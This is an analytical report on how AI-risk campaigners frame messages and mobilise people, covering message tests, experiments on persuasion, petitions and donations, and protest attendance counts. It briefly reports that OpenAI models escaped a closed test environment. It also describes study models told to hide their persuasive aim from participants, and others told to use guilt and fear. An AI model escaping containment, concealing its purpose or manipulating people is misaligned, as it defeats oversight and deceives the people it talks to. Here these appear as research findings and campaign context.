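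But people became most willing to act after reading the efficacy framing, which gave examples of successful protests, such as campaigns that kept a hospital department open or saved a library. It was also the only framing that increased the share of people who clicked through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP, though only by 2 percentage points. Yet it changed attitudes least. Warning that the right to protest was under threat, which is how campaigners usually defend that right, made people no more willing to act than the unrelated text did.

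This result matters for AI because the lab's AI trial compared messages about different harms with one another, but not with an account of a successful campaign. Someone like Theusch, the truck driver who felt unable to do anything about AI, might be moved more by an example of people like him getting a law passed than by a warning of a worse danger. That example could follow a warning about jobs or about extinction equally well.

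Efficacy may even partly explain why messages about the environment succeeded. A data centre needs planning permission and a water permit, and officials can refuse both, which Waging Nonviolence cites as a reason to favour data-centre campaigns. A reader who hears about water use can picture a meeting to attend, but it is much harder to say where to go to object to superintelligence.

Climate campaigners have far more message tests to draw on. A Stanford laboratory tried 17 approaches on 31,324 Americans, and The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that positive messages drove collective action, which fits poorly with the emphasis on anger. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) repeated earlier work on three highly cited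 strategies and found only limited evidence that they persuade anyone. In a larger test of the ten most-cited strategies, on 13,544 people, six had detectable effects. A ranking of AI messages from one trial in one country is therefore provisional at best, since even strategies that researchers have cited for years can fail when tested again.

### From present harms to catastrophe in one message

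Campaigners don't have to choose a single harm. The American research firm Engagious tried combining them in focus groups on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. These were dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a message in four steps:

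1. Problems that people already see, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. The break-in at Hugging Face, as an example of a problem that is emerging.
3. Future catastrophes, whether people cause them with AI or AI causes them by itself.
4. Specific government measures, including testing by the Department of Energy, reports of serious incidents, a "kill switch" and more say for citizens over data centres.

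In the July round, the argument for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. More details of the break-in came out over the following weeks, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of it. Most participants in August had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. The firm reports that the change made the argument considerably more persuasive.

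The second script also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction. Participants responded by bringing up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The films seem to have helped in these groups, perhaps because a real incident came first, although Trippenbach and colleagues had worried that such films make an AI takeover seem unreal.

The tests can't show how much of the improvement came from Hugging Face, because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. For instance, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. The firm doesn't report how many people took part, and focus groups are usually too small to measure an effect precisely. Engagious tracked opinion about risks and regulation, which may have little to do with whether anybody would give up an evening.

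The groups also do not show that a message has to start with present harms. The firm expected this and built both scripts around it, so nobody heard about catastrophe first. The more useful finding is that an incident persuaded conservatives when warnings from company heads had not. ControlAI and Irreplaceable both rely on warnings from insiders, and these groups suggest that such warnings may work badly on half the electorate unless they come with an example.

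### Do extinction warnings crowd out other worries?

Critics often say that extinction warnings distract people from the damage AI is already doing. If that were true, PauseAI's warnings would make Pull the Plug's work harder.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and the UK. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a source of immediate harm or as beneficial. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but concern about bias, misinformation, lost jobs and similar problems stayed high. Throughout, people worried more about these present harms than about extinction. In the University of Zurich announcement, Gilardi said that public discussion of immediate and future risks "shouldn't be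 'either-or'".

A blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, argues that this pattern is normal and that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. It notes that Hoes publicly described the danger as "sci-fi doom". If Hoes had a bias, it was against the people the result vindicates, which makes the result easier to trust.

The experiments did not test whether the issues compete for people's time, however. A person can worry about both extinction and school chatbots but can attend only one march in an afternoon. The experiments were also run when a model breaking out of its test environment was still hypothetical.

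### The case for leading with near harms

Besides recommending a better opening line, Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a popular movement built specifically around catastrophic risk is likely to be difficult and could be counterproductive. Existential risk came last in their test, which supports the claim that such a movement would be difficult. The test does not support the claim that it could be counterproductive, because best-worst choice cannot show whether a message makes people less willing to act than they were before.

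They plausibly suggest that campaigners lead with extinction anyway because warnings of mortal danger moved the AI safety community, whose members expect the same warnings to move everyone else.

Messages about near harms also appeal to people who reject the argument about extinction. One reader of *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the risk "massively overblown" and ruled out joining a movement devoted solely to it, partly out of fear that such a movement would help AI companies with their marketing. The reader would, however, join a movement about harms that are plainly visible now. Even a better extinction message probably would not recruit this person, and a campaign that wants a majority needs many people with similar views.

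The rest of the case depends on what happens once people are involved. Trippenbach and colleagues compare AI to the environment, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting political agenda. They argue that outrage about a teenager's suicide could lead to laws that require safety tests before release and independent audits, impose liability for harm and protect whistleblowers. All of these measures might also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

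Britain's Online Safety Act is a partial precedent for a law that is prompted partly by a narrow case and later broadened. The death of Molly Russell, a teenager to whom Instagram had promoted harmful content, helped to bring about the Act, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. But the Act covers services that people use, and a company could build superintelligence without offering it to the public. OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment, so rules for products might have done nothing to stop them.

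### What the strategy could cost

People who join a campaign over an immediate harm may leave once they get what they asked for. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that a campaign could stop at age limits for chatbots, parental controls or content warnings, and that companies could portray it as a moral panic. Retraining schemes might satisfy someone who fears for their job without making any model safer. A ban on a local data centre may only move it to another county.

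*The As-If Machine* (2026), a paper on personalised stories about policy risks, cites earlier research in which stories that focused too much on an individual case did not necessarily change attitudes to the system behind it. A moving story about one child and one chatbot may therefore get attention without building much support for regulating a whole industry. Another study the paper cites found that stories change social attitudes best when they stay connected to credible and typical causes.

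In the July focus groups, participants supported all six measures that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Conservatives disliked the idea of "more regulation" but were more receptive to particular rules. So campaigners may not need to convince everyone that AI could cause extinction to win approval for a kill switch. But they would still need supporters who will work for a kill switch even when a content warning is easier to get, and approval in a focus group doesn't guarantee that.

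The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes that campaigners direct public pressure towards specific safeguards and work closely with the people who draft them. This seems sensible, because a supporter worried about children could call for independent testing as easily as for age limits if somebody suggests it early.

Supporters might also feel misled. Someone who joins to protect the local water supply might learn six months later that the organisers mainly want to ban superintelligence. They might not object, but they might reasonably wonder what else the group had kept quiet about, and a hostile journalist would ask the same question. Nobody seems to have tested how people react to such a discovery.

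Campaigners can largely avoid the problem by being open about the larger danger from the start. The message from the focus groups does this, since it gets to catastrophe within one script. Campaigners can also form a coalition, in which each group can lead with what it actually believes. PauseAI's British branch says in *One year of PauseAI UK* that it and Pull the Plug had equal numbers at their joint march in February. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Pull the Plug, told Transformer that the two kinds of concern don't have to be "played out against each other".

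Leading with extinction may also make sense in some settings. Average scores favour messages with wide appeal, but a campaign seeking a few very committed volunteers needs the message that works best on them. In the invented table, one person in ten chose extinction as the best message. An organisation that talked only about jobs would do better with the other nine, but it might lose the person who would have volunteered five days a week.

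Message length may also matter. A best-worst test describes extinction in about a sentence, which is hardly enough to explain why a company's product might kill everyone. The audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed at Harvard heard a full talk and a discussion, and their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. People who had not chosen to attend might respond less, but the result suggests that a longer explanation can have more effect than a one-line test shows.

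A personal story might help too. *The As-If Machine* describes a tool that uses generative AI to help people imagine how a distant policy risk would affect their own lives. In experiments, the tool made such risks feel closer. However, each experiment compared it with only one standard story. The researchers also measured closeness at the same time as the outcome, so they can't tell whether feeling closer to the risk changed people's answers. If the approach holds up, campaigners could make extinction less abstract instead of talking about a different harm.

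On the present evidence, near-term harms are the better opening for a broad audience, as long as the message then turns to the larger danger and asks for measures that would reduce it. There is little reason to open with near-term concerns such as water bills when speaking to people who have come to a talk about superintelligence.

### Whether the older tests still hold

All of these tests took place before the most severe of the autumn's warnings about AI. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern in September 2026, after a week of such warnings. The change is harder to see in the United States, where about as many people said in September as in February that AI was moving too fast.

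News that raises general concern would change the rankings only if it helped some arguments more than others. If every argument became more persuasive by the same amount, the best-worst scores would not change, and neither would the order in the British trial.

News can affect how people respond to messages. In the week when coverage of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, generating sexualised images peaked, Social Change Lab noticed a surge of anger about child safety in participants' written answers. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security raised the scores of their messages about weapons. The Hugging Face break-in should have helped messages about extinction more than those on any other theme, because it made the danger more plausible, and the August focus groups are some evidence that it did.

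The break-in may now have a different effect as a message. In August it was news to most participants. By late September most Americans had followed the news of the AI companies' call for a slowdown, and many of them had probably heard about the Hugging Face break-in too. Campaigners might now be able to mention it without a long explanation, but they can no longer count on it to horrify people.

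Messages about near-term harms probably still work better than messages about extinction, at least for most Americans, because the cost of living and healthcare still dominated their priorities in October. The gap has probably narrowed. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, also doubts that campaigners need more public concern. Wiblin (2026) writes in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already want AI developed more carefully, but that it "isn't yet extremely important to them".

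New tests would be quick and cheap. The American test took two days of fieldwork, and Social Change Lab's original plan budgeted about $13,000 to recruit participants in two countries. A repeat could give one group the extinction argument alone, a second group the argument after an account of the break-in, and a third group the argument followed by an example of a successful campaign.

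## Which appeals make people act: experiments with petitions, donations and social media posts

New message tests would be more useful if they recorded what people did afterwards as well as what they said they would do. People may exaggerate their willingness to act, but this matters little when comparing messages if they exaggerate equally after reading each one. A more serious problem is that the message after which the most people say they will act may not be the one that produces the most action, which could lead campaigners to choose the wrong message.

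*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial of 17 climate appeals that The Stanford Daily reported. Among the Americans who read no appeal, 65% committed to attending a climate march, but only 41% wrote to their representative when the researchers offered to deliver the letter, and 19% reported signing a petition. Signing takes far less effort than marching, so many of the people who promised to march probably never would.

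The best appeal also depended on the action. A text about successful campaigns and the pleasure of joining them produced the largest increase, 10 percentage points, in an index of public advocacy based partly on promises. But an appeal to patriotism got the most people to write letters, raising the share who wrote from 41% to about 47%, and an appeal to keep America's nature pure and sacred raised the most money. The leading appeals often had effects too similar to rank with confidence. Still, a campaigner who wanted letters but judged the texts by people's promises might have chosen the wrong one.

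### Conversations about real petitions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report the two largest experiments on AI persuasion and political action in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. They recruited 14,779 UK adults in September 2025 and March 2026 and randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on topics including nuclear war, child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs.

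Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it, then exchanged messages with an AI model for about seven minutes. Most talked to a model instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. The rest, about a fifth, discussed a neutral topic such as recycling. Everyone then had the chance to sign. The researchers counted a signature only if the person went to a separate web page, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and clicked the button.

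The table gives the difference between people who had the persuasive conversation and people who had the neutral one:

| Action | 2025 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directed charity money from the study to the petition's sponsor, not an alternative | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of their own bonus donated to the sponsor | +4.9 points | |
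| Clicks on a tedious task that raised 3p a click, up to 100 clicks | +2.3 clicks | |

Every 100 conversations produced about 13 extra signatures in the first experiment and 20 in the second. The neutral group could sign too, so the extra signatures came from the conversation and not just from the offer of a petition. The effects on money and effort were smaller. The sponsor received an average of 8p more per person, and the effect on clicking was no longer detectable when the researchers left out the child poverty petition.

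The conversations did much less to change people's minds. In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by 0.15 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, but with so few combinations and strategies to compare, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate one.

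Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of the eight ways to get a signature, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments added 20.6. A model that could combine all the strategies added 23.7. Even the worst strategy worked well, so campaigners need not worry much about which one they choose.

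In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. The finding needs replicating, but it is relevant to campaigns that have many supporters but few who act. Someone who already agrees may need help taking the next step more than another reason to agree. Klandermans and Oegema's account of the steps to joining a peace march implies the same.

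### Getting people to give money

A donation is a stricter test than a signature because the donor gives up money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI model with 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Each participant had a text conversation of about ten minutes with the model or a canvasser, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

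People who had talked to the AI gave 21p more on average than people who had discussed something unrelated, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 7p more. The AI persuaded more people to give, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts.

This does not mean that an AI would beat a canvasser on a doorstep, because the canvassers had to type, and the software stopped them from pasting in prepared text or composing a reply while they waited. In the same researchers' experiments on political opinions, AI models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while champion debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Speed and length may explain less of the donation result, though, since giving people facts about the issue added fewer signatures than any other strategy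 in the petition study.

The effect on donations did not last. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on what people gave. One conversation apparently did not create a lasting habit of giving, which matters to an organisation looking for monthly donors.

The model in this experiment raised donations by 21% of the bonus, compared with 5% for the models in the petition study. It had instructions to ask for money and explain what a donation would achieve, whereas most of the earlier conversations were about signing. Save the Children is also better known than some of the petitions' sponsors. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that campaigners should ask directly for the action they want, because someone who agrees to sign may not also donate.

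Other researchers have had less success persuading people to donate. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. In the part on public policy, some participants talked to an AI that argued for one side, and others read cards that did the same. The conversations made people more willing to sign a petition than the cards did, but not detectably more likely to donate. Participants didn't know that the petitions and charities were invented.

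Some of the models in that study were instructed to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt and fear. These tactics appeared in 30.3% of those models' replies and 8.8% of the other models' replies, but participants who talked to the two kinds of model did not differ detectably in their willingness to sign. A campaign that avoids guilt and fear may therefore lose very few signatures.

Short texts are even less effective at increasing donations. Voelkel and colleagues tested ten climate messages, and some shifted attitudes by as much as 4 percentage points, but none increased donations. Goldwert and colleagues' text about purity did increase donations, so short texts can work, but a campaign would be unwise to rely on them.

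### A field test on Facebook

Everyone in these experiments was paid for their attention, but campaigners usually have to attract the attention of people who are doing something else. Extinction Rebellion's British branch let researchers test ways to do this. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomised trial on more than 350,000 Facebook users in and around Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford. In the week before a local climate talk, each user saw one version of an ad for it. The wording was either a polite request or an instruction along the lines of "don't stand by idly", and the picture showed flooding, a protest or a diverse group of people.

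Instructions drew more clicks on the link to the talk than requests did, and pictures of flooding drew more than other pictures. Ads that combined an instruction with a flooding picture drew the most. People in earlier focus groups had said they preferred polite requests, according to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026). An organiser who followed that preference would have chosen an ad that drew fewer clicks. The trial doesn't prove that anyone misjudged their own reactions, because the focus groups and the Facebook users were different people.

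Even the best ad drew clicks from only about 2% of users in the most responsive city and about 1.5% in the other two, according to *Currently reading Shreedhar et al. (2026) on "Tell don't ask"* (Glessmer, 2026), a blog post about the paper. The best and worst ads therefore can't have differed by more than about two clicks per 100 people. Even a difference that small is worth having when an ad can reach hundreds of thousands of people.

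A click is also weak evidence of commitment. Glessmer points out that some people may have clicked out of curiosity or to confirm their prejudices, and the researchers could not measure how many went to the talks. An instruction might attract more clicks and still put off the people most likely to become members.

Interviewed in *Tell, don't ask*, Shreedhar (2026) suggests that a polite tone undermines a message about an emergency because the two don't match. If so, campaigners who say that AI could kill everyone and then gently invite people to consider sharing a post may sound as though they don't believe their own warning. The explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it. Shreedhar's remark that "asking nicely backfires" goes further than the evidence, because the researchers compared ads only with one another and could show only that polite ads did less well than the others.

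Every user saw an ad for a talk nearby, so the trial can't show how much advertising a local event helped. The local risk of flooding did not predict the response. Shreedhar notes that users in Cardiff responded less than those in Birmingham despite a higher flood risk, perhaps because they didn't know about the risk or connect it with climate change.

### A talk that changed beliefs

Unlike the Facebook trial, the Harvard event on 11 March 2026 had a small audience that gave the subject about an hour of attention, and the researchers recorded only opinions. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked its own questions.

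The median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates how much people's estimates changed. People chose from seven bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each band. The median could therefore rise by 20 points when a few people near the middle moved up one band. The average rose much less, and 61% of the 89 people chose the same band both times. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

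The event had no comparison group. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study, and people who have just heard him argue for a conclusion may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. The result also leaves out about half of the roughly 180 attendees, who did not complete both surveys.

The larger problem for recruitment is that the survey did not measure action. Nearly everyone in the audience already agreed that the risk deserved priority, and the petition experiments suggest that such people are the most likely to respond to a request. The audience already had a survey link to open on their phones, so the organisers could have shown half of them a petition before the talk and the other half the same petition afterwards, to learn whether an hour of argument leads more people to sign.

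### How far the results apply to AI risk

None of the petitions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments called for a pause in AI development. The petition against facial recognition, which uses AI, was probably the closest in subject, and the one about nuclear war was the closest in scale. The effects on signing were fairly consistent across petitions, with no sign that a catastrophic subject makes people unwilling to sign. But the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament sponsored the nuclear petition, and most people already know what a nuclear weapon does, whereas a new group warning about superintelligence has more to explain in seven minutes.

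The finding about existing supporters seems the most likely to apply to AI campaigns, because they have so many sympathisers who have not acted. In Social Change Lab's trial of AI messages, more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition. This suggests that many people will sign a petition about AI when they have one in front of them, at least in a paid survey.

Getting that much attention outside a survey is harder. If a million people saw an AI campaign's ad and it did as well as the best climate ad in the most responsive city, about 20,000 would click. If all of them then had a conversation as effective as those in the petition study, an additional 2,600 to 3,900 people would sign, or less than 0.4% of those who saw the ad. The real figure could be higher if the people who click are already sympathetic, but many would surely leave before the conversation ended.

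Paying people to talk is another option. At the study's rate of about £12 an hour, seven minutes costs £1.40, or between £7 and £11 per extra signature before other expenses. That is expensive for a petition signature, though it might be reasonable for a letter to a wavering legislator.

A campaign could also show people how many others have already signed. In a field experiment on petitions and donations, Margetts, John and colleagues (2011) found that this had the strongest effect when the number was above a million. The *Statement on Superintelligence* has about 134,000 signatures, so showing its total may not persuade many people to sign.

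An AI campaign that used a chatbot to recruit people would face two problems. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies behind the most persuasive models can decide which positions the models will argue for, and those companies are often the campaign's targets. Supporters might also resent learning that a model had hidden its purpose, as the models in the petition study did. Human volunteers avoid both problems, and PauseAI's welcome calls already let them help a newcomer plan a first action.

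Advice about wording and pictures transfers least well to AI campaigns. The most effective combination of the two on Facebook differed between three British cities, even though the ads were for the same cause. AI campaigners also have no obvious equivalent of a photograph of a flooded street. A photograph of a data centre shows something real and local, but it doesn't show the danger of losing control of AI.

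All these experiments asked for small actions that participants could complete on a screen. None of the researchers recorded whether anyone went to a march, gave up an evening every week or changed jobs. The best evidence on those actions is how many people have responded when real campaigns asked for them.

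## Who has turned up: campaigns about AI from 2023 to 2026

Marches are the easiest of these larger commitments to count, but nobody seems to have kept a consistent record of attendance at protests about AI, so the figures below come from organisers and from reporters who were there. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, quotes an organiser's memory of PauseAI UK's first protest. Volpicelli (2023) reported for Politico in *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, and Torrez (2026) reported for a local television station in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. The figure for the largest march comes from *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Caracas newspaper Ciudad CCS, and from Mills. Neither explains who counted the marchers. Royle (2026) covered the December march for the newspaper Socialist Worker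 in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*.

| Date | Place | People | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | 2 | One of the two, in Foot |
| 23 May 2023 | Microsoft, Brussels | 5 | Volpicelli |
| Summer 2025 | London | A few dozen | Transformer |
| 28 February 2026 | London | More than 300 | PauseAI |
| | | About 300 at the peak | Transformer |
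| | | 500 over the whole day | Pull the Plug, in Transformer |
| 17 September 2026 | Technology conference, San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 20 October 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | About two dozen | KQED |
| 21 November 2026 | London | About 1,000 | Ciudad CCS; Mills |
| 5 December 2026 | London | Hundreds | Royle; Mills |

The largest crowd has grown quickly, from two people to about a thousand in three and a half years, but it is still small. The Dutch march against cruise missiles in 1983 was about 500 times as large, though the Netherlands then had a fifth of Britain's present population.

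### What the counts leave out

Attendance figures for the same march can differ widely. *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (Evans, 2026) reports about 100 people at the warm-up rally in February, which is compatible with 300 at the peak, since people arrive late. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 includes everyone who came at any point, as well as those at a discussion after the march. *March Against the Machines* (Extinction Rebellion UK, 2026), a volunteer's account of the same day, puts the crowd in the thousands, which doesn't fit any of the other figures.

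Successful events are also more likely to have published attendance figures. PauseAI lists 15 protests between May 2023 and February 2024, in cities including London, New York and Melbourne, but gives no attendance figures for them. It did publish a figure for February 2026, when it announced a record. There don't seem to be reliable counts for the San Francisco marches in March and July 2026, or for those elsewhere on 14 November. Boston 25 News (2026), in *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development*, reports a plan for two days later, so it can't show how many students left class. The table therefore shows how large these protests can get, and a typical one was probably much smaller.

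A headcount also doesn't distinguish people on their first march from people on their tenth. The published figures don't show how many of the 300 people who marched in February came back in November. If all of them did, the campaign had found about 700 new marchers. If none did, it had found about 1,000 but lost 300, which would be a worrying sign for a movement that needs people to stay.

### The October walkout

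The National Walkout to Freeze AI had far more organisations behind it than any of the London marches. Irreplaceable first listed 18 partners, including a nurses' union, climate campaigners and a women's movement. It later listed 22 on its page and invited anyone to host a walkout. It also set a high standard for comparison by citing the million people who filled Central Park in New York on 12 June 1982 to demand a nuclear freeze.

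KQED reports that activists rallied across 50 cities and college campuses. About two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. If the other sites drew similar crowds, about 1,200 people took part nationally.

Turnout in San Francisco may have been unusually low, so suppose the average site drew ten times as many people, for a total of 12,000. Quinnipiac's September poll suggests that about 80 million American adults (30%) wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI for now. Even if 12,000 people walked out, that was only about one in 7,000 of them. By comparison, about one in 18 opponents of the missiles took part in the Dutch demonstration that Klandermans and Oegema studied.

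The day of the week probably explains some of the difference. The walkout was on a Tuesday and the September rally in San Francisco was on a Thursday morning, while all three large London marches were on Saturdays. People with jobs can give up free time more easily than they can leave work.

Irreplaceable had also existed for only about two months, whereas the Dutch churches had spent years building support. It relied on its partners' networks, but a partner that adds its logo to a web page hasn't necessarily asked its members to take part. For the next walkout, it would be useful to know how many partners emailed their members about it and how many had local organisers who telephoned people they knew.

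The timing should have helped, since Hubinger's warning was six weeks old and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both spoken publicly about the danger in mid-September. That news did prompt people to sign up. Foot reports that tens of thousands joined PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Foot gives no source for the number, but the group's director, Joseph Miller, also spoke of "huge numbers of people joining for the first time".

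Far fewer people came to protests. The San Francisco rally on 17 September, at the height of the coverage, drew two dozen. PauseAI UK had two months to organise its November march, and about 1,000 people came. If 20,000 people had signed up in September and all the marchers were among them, one in 20 of those who signed up marched. The true share must be lower, because some of the marchers had supported the group for years. So a burst of frightening news can quickly bring a campaign many sign-ups, but most of those people will not come to a protest.

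### Does attendance double every seven months?

After the February march, PauseAI UK said that attendance at its protests had been doubling about every seven months, though it called the pattern very rough. It also described a future in which the doubling continues, a serious AI accident alarms the country and a million people march in Westminster.

If attendance doubles every seven months, then after t months a crowd of N people becomes

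N × 2^(t/7)

Growing from 1,000 people to a million takes about ten doublings. At seven months per doubling, that is 70 months, or nearly six years, so a march that starts with 1,000 people in November 2026 would reach a million in September 2032. PauseAI tells newcomers that too little time remains to train for useful alignment research, so it may not think it has six years.

The seven months could be wrong, however. Two counts are enough to calculate a doubling time:

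doubling time = months between the counts ÷ log₂(later count ÷ earlier count)

Here are the results if the later count is always the 1,000 people of 21 November 2026:

| Earlier count | Months before November march | Doubling time | Time from 1,000 to a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in London, May 2023 | 42 | 4.7 months | 3.9 years |
| 5 in Brussels, May 2023 | 42 | 5.5 months | 4.6 years |
| A few dozen in London, summer 2025 (taken as 50) | 16.8 | 3.9 months | 3.2 years |
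| 150 in London, February 2026 (PauseAI's half) | 8.7 | 3.2 months | 2.7 years |
| 300 in London, February 2026 (peak) | 8.7 | 5.0 months | 4.2 years |
| 500 in London, February 2026 (whole day) | 8.7 | 8.7 months | 7.3 years |

The last three rows describe the same two marches, and the doubling time ranges from three months to nearly nine depending on how the first march is counted. PauseAI UK says it supplied about half of February's marchers, and it organised November's march itself, so 150 is arguably the fairest starting point for measuring PauseAI's own growth. For the growth of AI protest in general, 300 or 500 is better.

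The November march was also a test of the claim, since it took place after the claim was made. If attendance doubled every seven months, a February crowd of 300 would have grown to about 710 by November, and a crowd of 500 to about 1,190. The actual crowd was 1,000, between the two predictions. Attendance has clearly grown, but the data are too poor to confirm a particular rate.

There are also reasons to doubt that the growth is steady. According to Miller, one protest in early 2025 was small because he had little time to organise it. If attendance depends that much on one person's available time, a rise may reflect better organising rather than public feeling that will keep growing by itself. The November march followed the most alarming two months of AI news so far, which no campaign can arrange to repeat. Two weeks later, Pull the Plug's march along the same route drew hundreds.

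No crowd can keep doubling for long. If attendance kept doubling every seven months, it would reach the entire population of the UK by the spring of 2036. Small movements can grow quickly because their first members have many sympathetic friends they haven't yet asked. Growth slows as they run out of such friends. We can't tell when that will happen from a series that ends at 1,000.

### A data centre down the road

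Opposition to data centres can draw many people to meetings in a small town. The company XLinks wants to build a large data centre and a battery storage site near Great Torrington in north Devon, and a local campaigner told Royle that hundreds of people had joined public meetings about the plan. If "hundreds" means only 200, and they all live in the town, about one in 30 of its roughly 6,000 residents has been to a meeting. The same share of London's population would be 300,000 people, 300 times as many as joined the November march.

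The figure comes from an opponent of the scheme, who also said that the whole town was against it. It is also easier to attend a meeting nearby than to march through London. But 35 people from the Devon campaign travelled to London by coach for the march on 5 December. That is between one in six and one in 25 of those who attend the meetings, depending on how many hundreds attend.

Local campaigns are easier to join for several reasons. The harm falls on a few thousand people instead of eight billion, so each has more to lose. An extra person is more noticeable in a village hall than at a march in Whitehall, and Olson argued that people tend to stay at home when taking part would make no noticeable difference. Neighbours also tell each other about the plan and can see who didn't come to the meeting.

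Residents can also take part in this argument. A farmer and local councillor told Royle that the site would need billions of litres of water in a very dry year, and that the area had just had one. XLinks says its closed-loop system won't drain local supplies. People who have farmed through a drought can question a company about water with some authority, but few of them could do the same about whether an AI model will pursue the goals its makers intended.

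A campaign that looks winnable can still fail. Residents of Brick Lane in east London and their council objected to a scheme for housing, offices and a data centre at the old Truman Brewery. A campaigner told the December rally that the housing minister, Angela Rayner, had approved it despite their objections. A council's power to refuse permission protects residents less if ministers can overrule it. Neither case shows how often such campaigns succeed, since both groups were at the march because their fight was unfinished or had gone badly.

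AI campaigners have started to work with these groups. The environmental charity Global Action Plan coordinated several demonstrations against data centres on the weekend of the February march, and the march's organisers told Transformer that the charity supported them. Pull The Plug's *About Us* introduces a staff member who follows existing data-centre campaigns and looks for ways to strengthen them. Judging by the coach from Devon, this can bring people to a national march. It is less clear whether they would come to one about superintelligence that did not mention water.

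### Marching with people who want something else

Pull the Plug openly recruits through other movements. The form on its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* page lets people choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. This makes sense given the research on personal ties, because a trade unionist who joins the union bloc will probably know some of the people in it.

As a march becomes broader, it becomes less clear what the marchers are asking for. Rachael Kent, a lecturer who had won a legal case against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke at the February march, and Transformer reports that the speech hardly touched on AI. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, someone who had gone because they were worried about extinction concluded that the event was mostly about tech billionaires being bad. They would feel better about having gone if journalists covered it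 as a march about extinction, and would otherwise regret having added to the numbers.

This person came for the extinction argument and felt that others were using their presence to support something else, which is the reverse of the risk that people who join over near-term harms later feel misled. It is one person's reaction, and the march was still several times larger than anything PauseAI UK had managed alone. But that person belongs to the small group most likely to volunteer for years, so a coalition could gain many occasional marchers and lose a few people who would have done much more.

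### Paying people who already have an audience

Campaigners have also begun paying online creators to reach viewers. ControlAI's own YouTube videos had a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. A video it paid an established creator to make had 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored on the science channel SciShow had 1.8 million.

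Other organisations run programmes for creators. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their output in that time was about AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. Many of the creators had little previous connection with AI safety; one had made videos about romance novels and others had been climate activists. Janet Oganah, who posts mostly about AI and jobs, reaches viewers whom PauseAI would have trouble reaching from a street in King's Cross. Her audience is about 70% women and includes many people in East Africa and the African diaspora.

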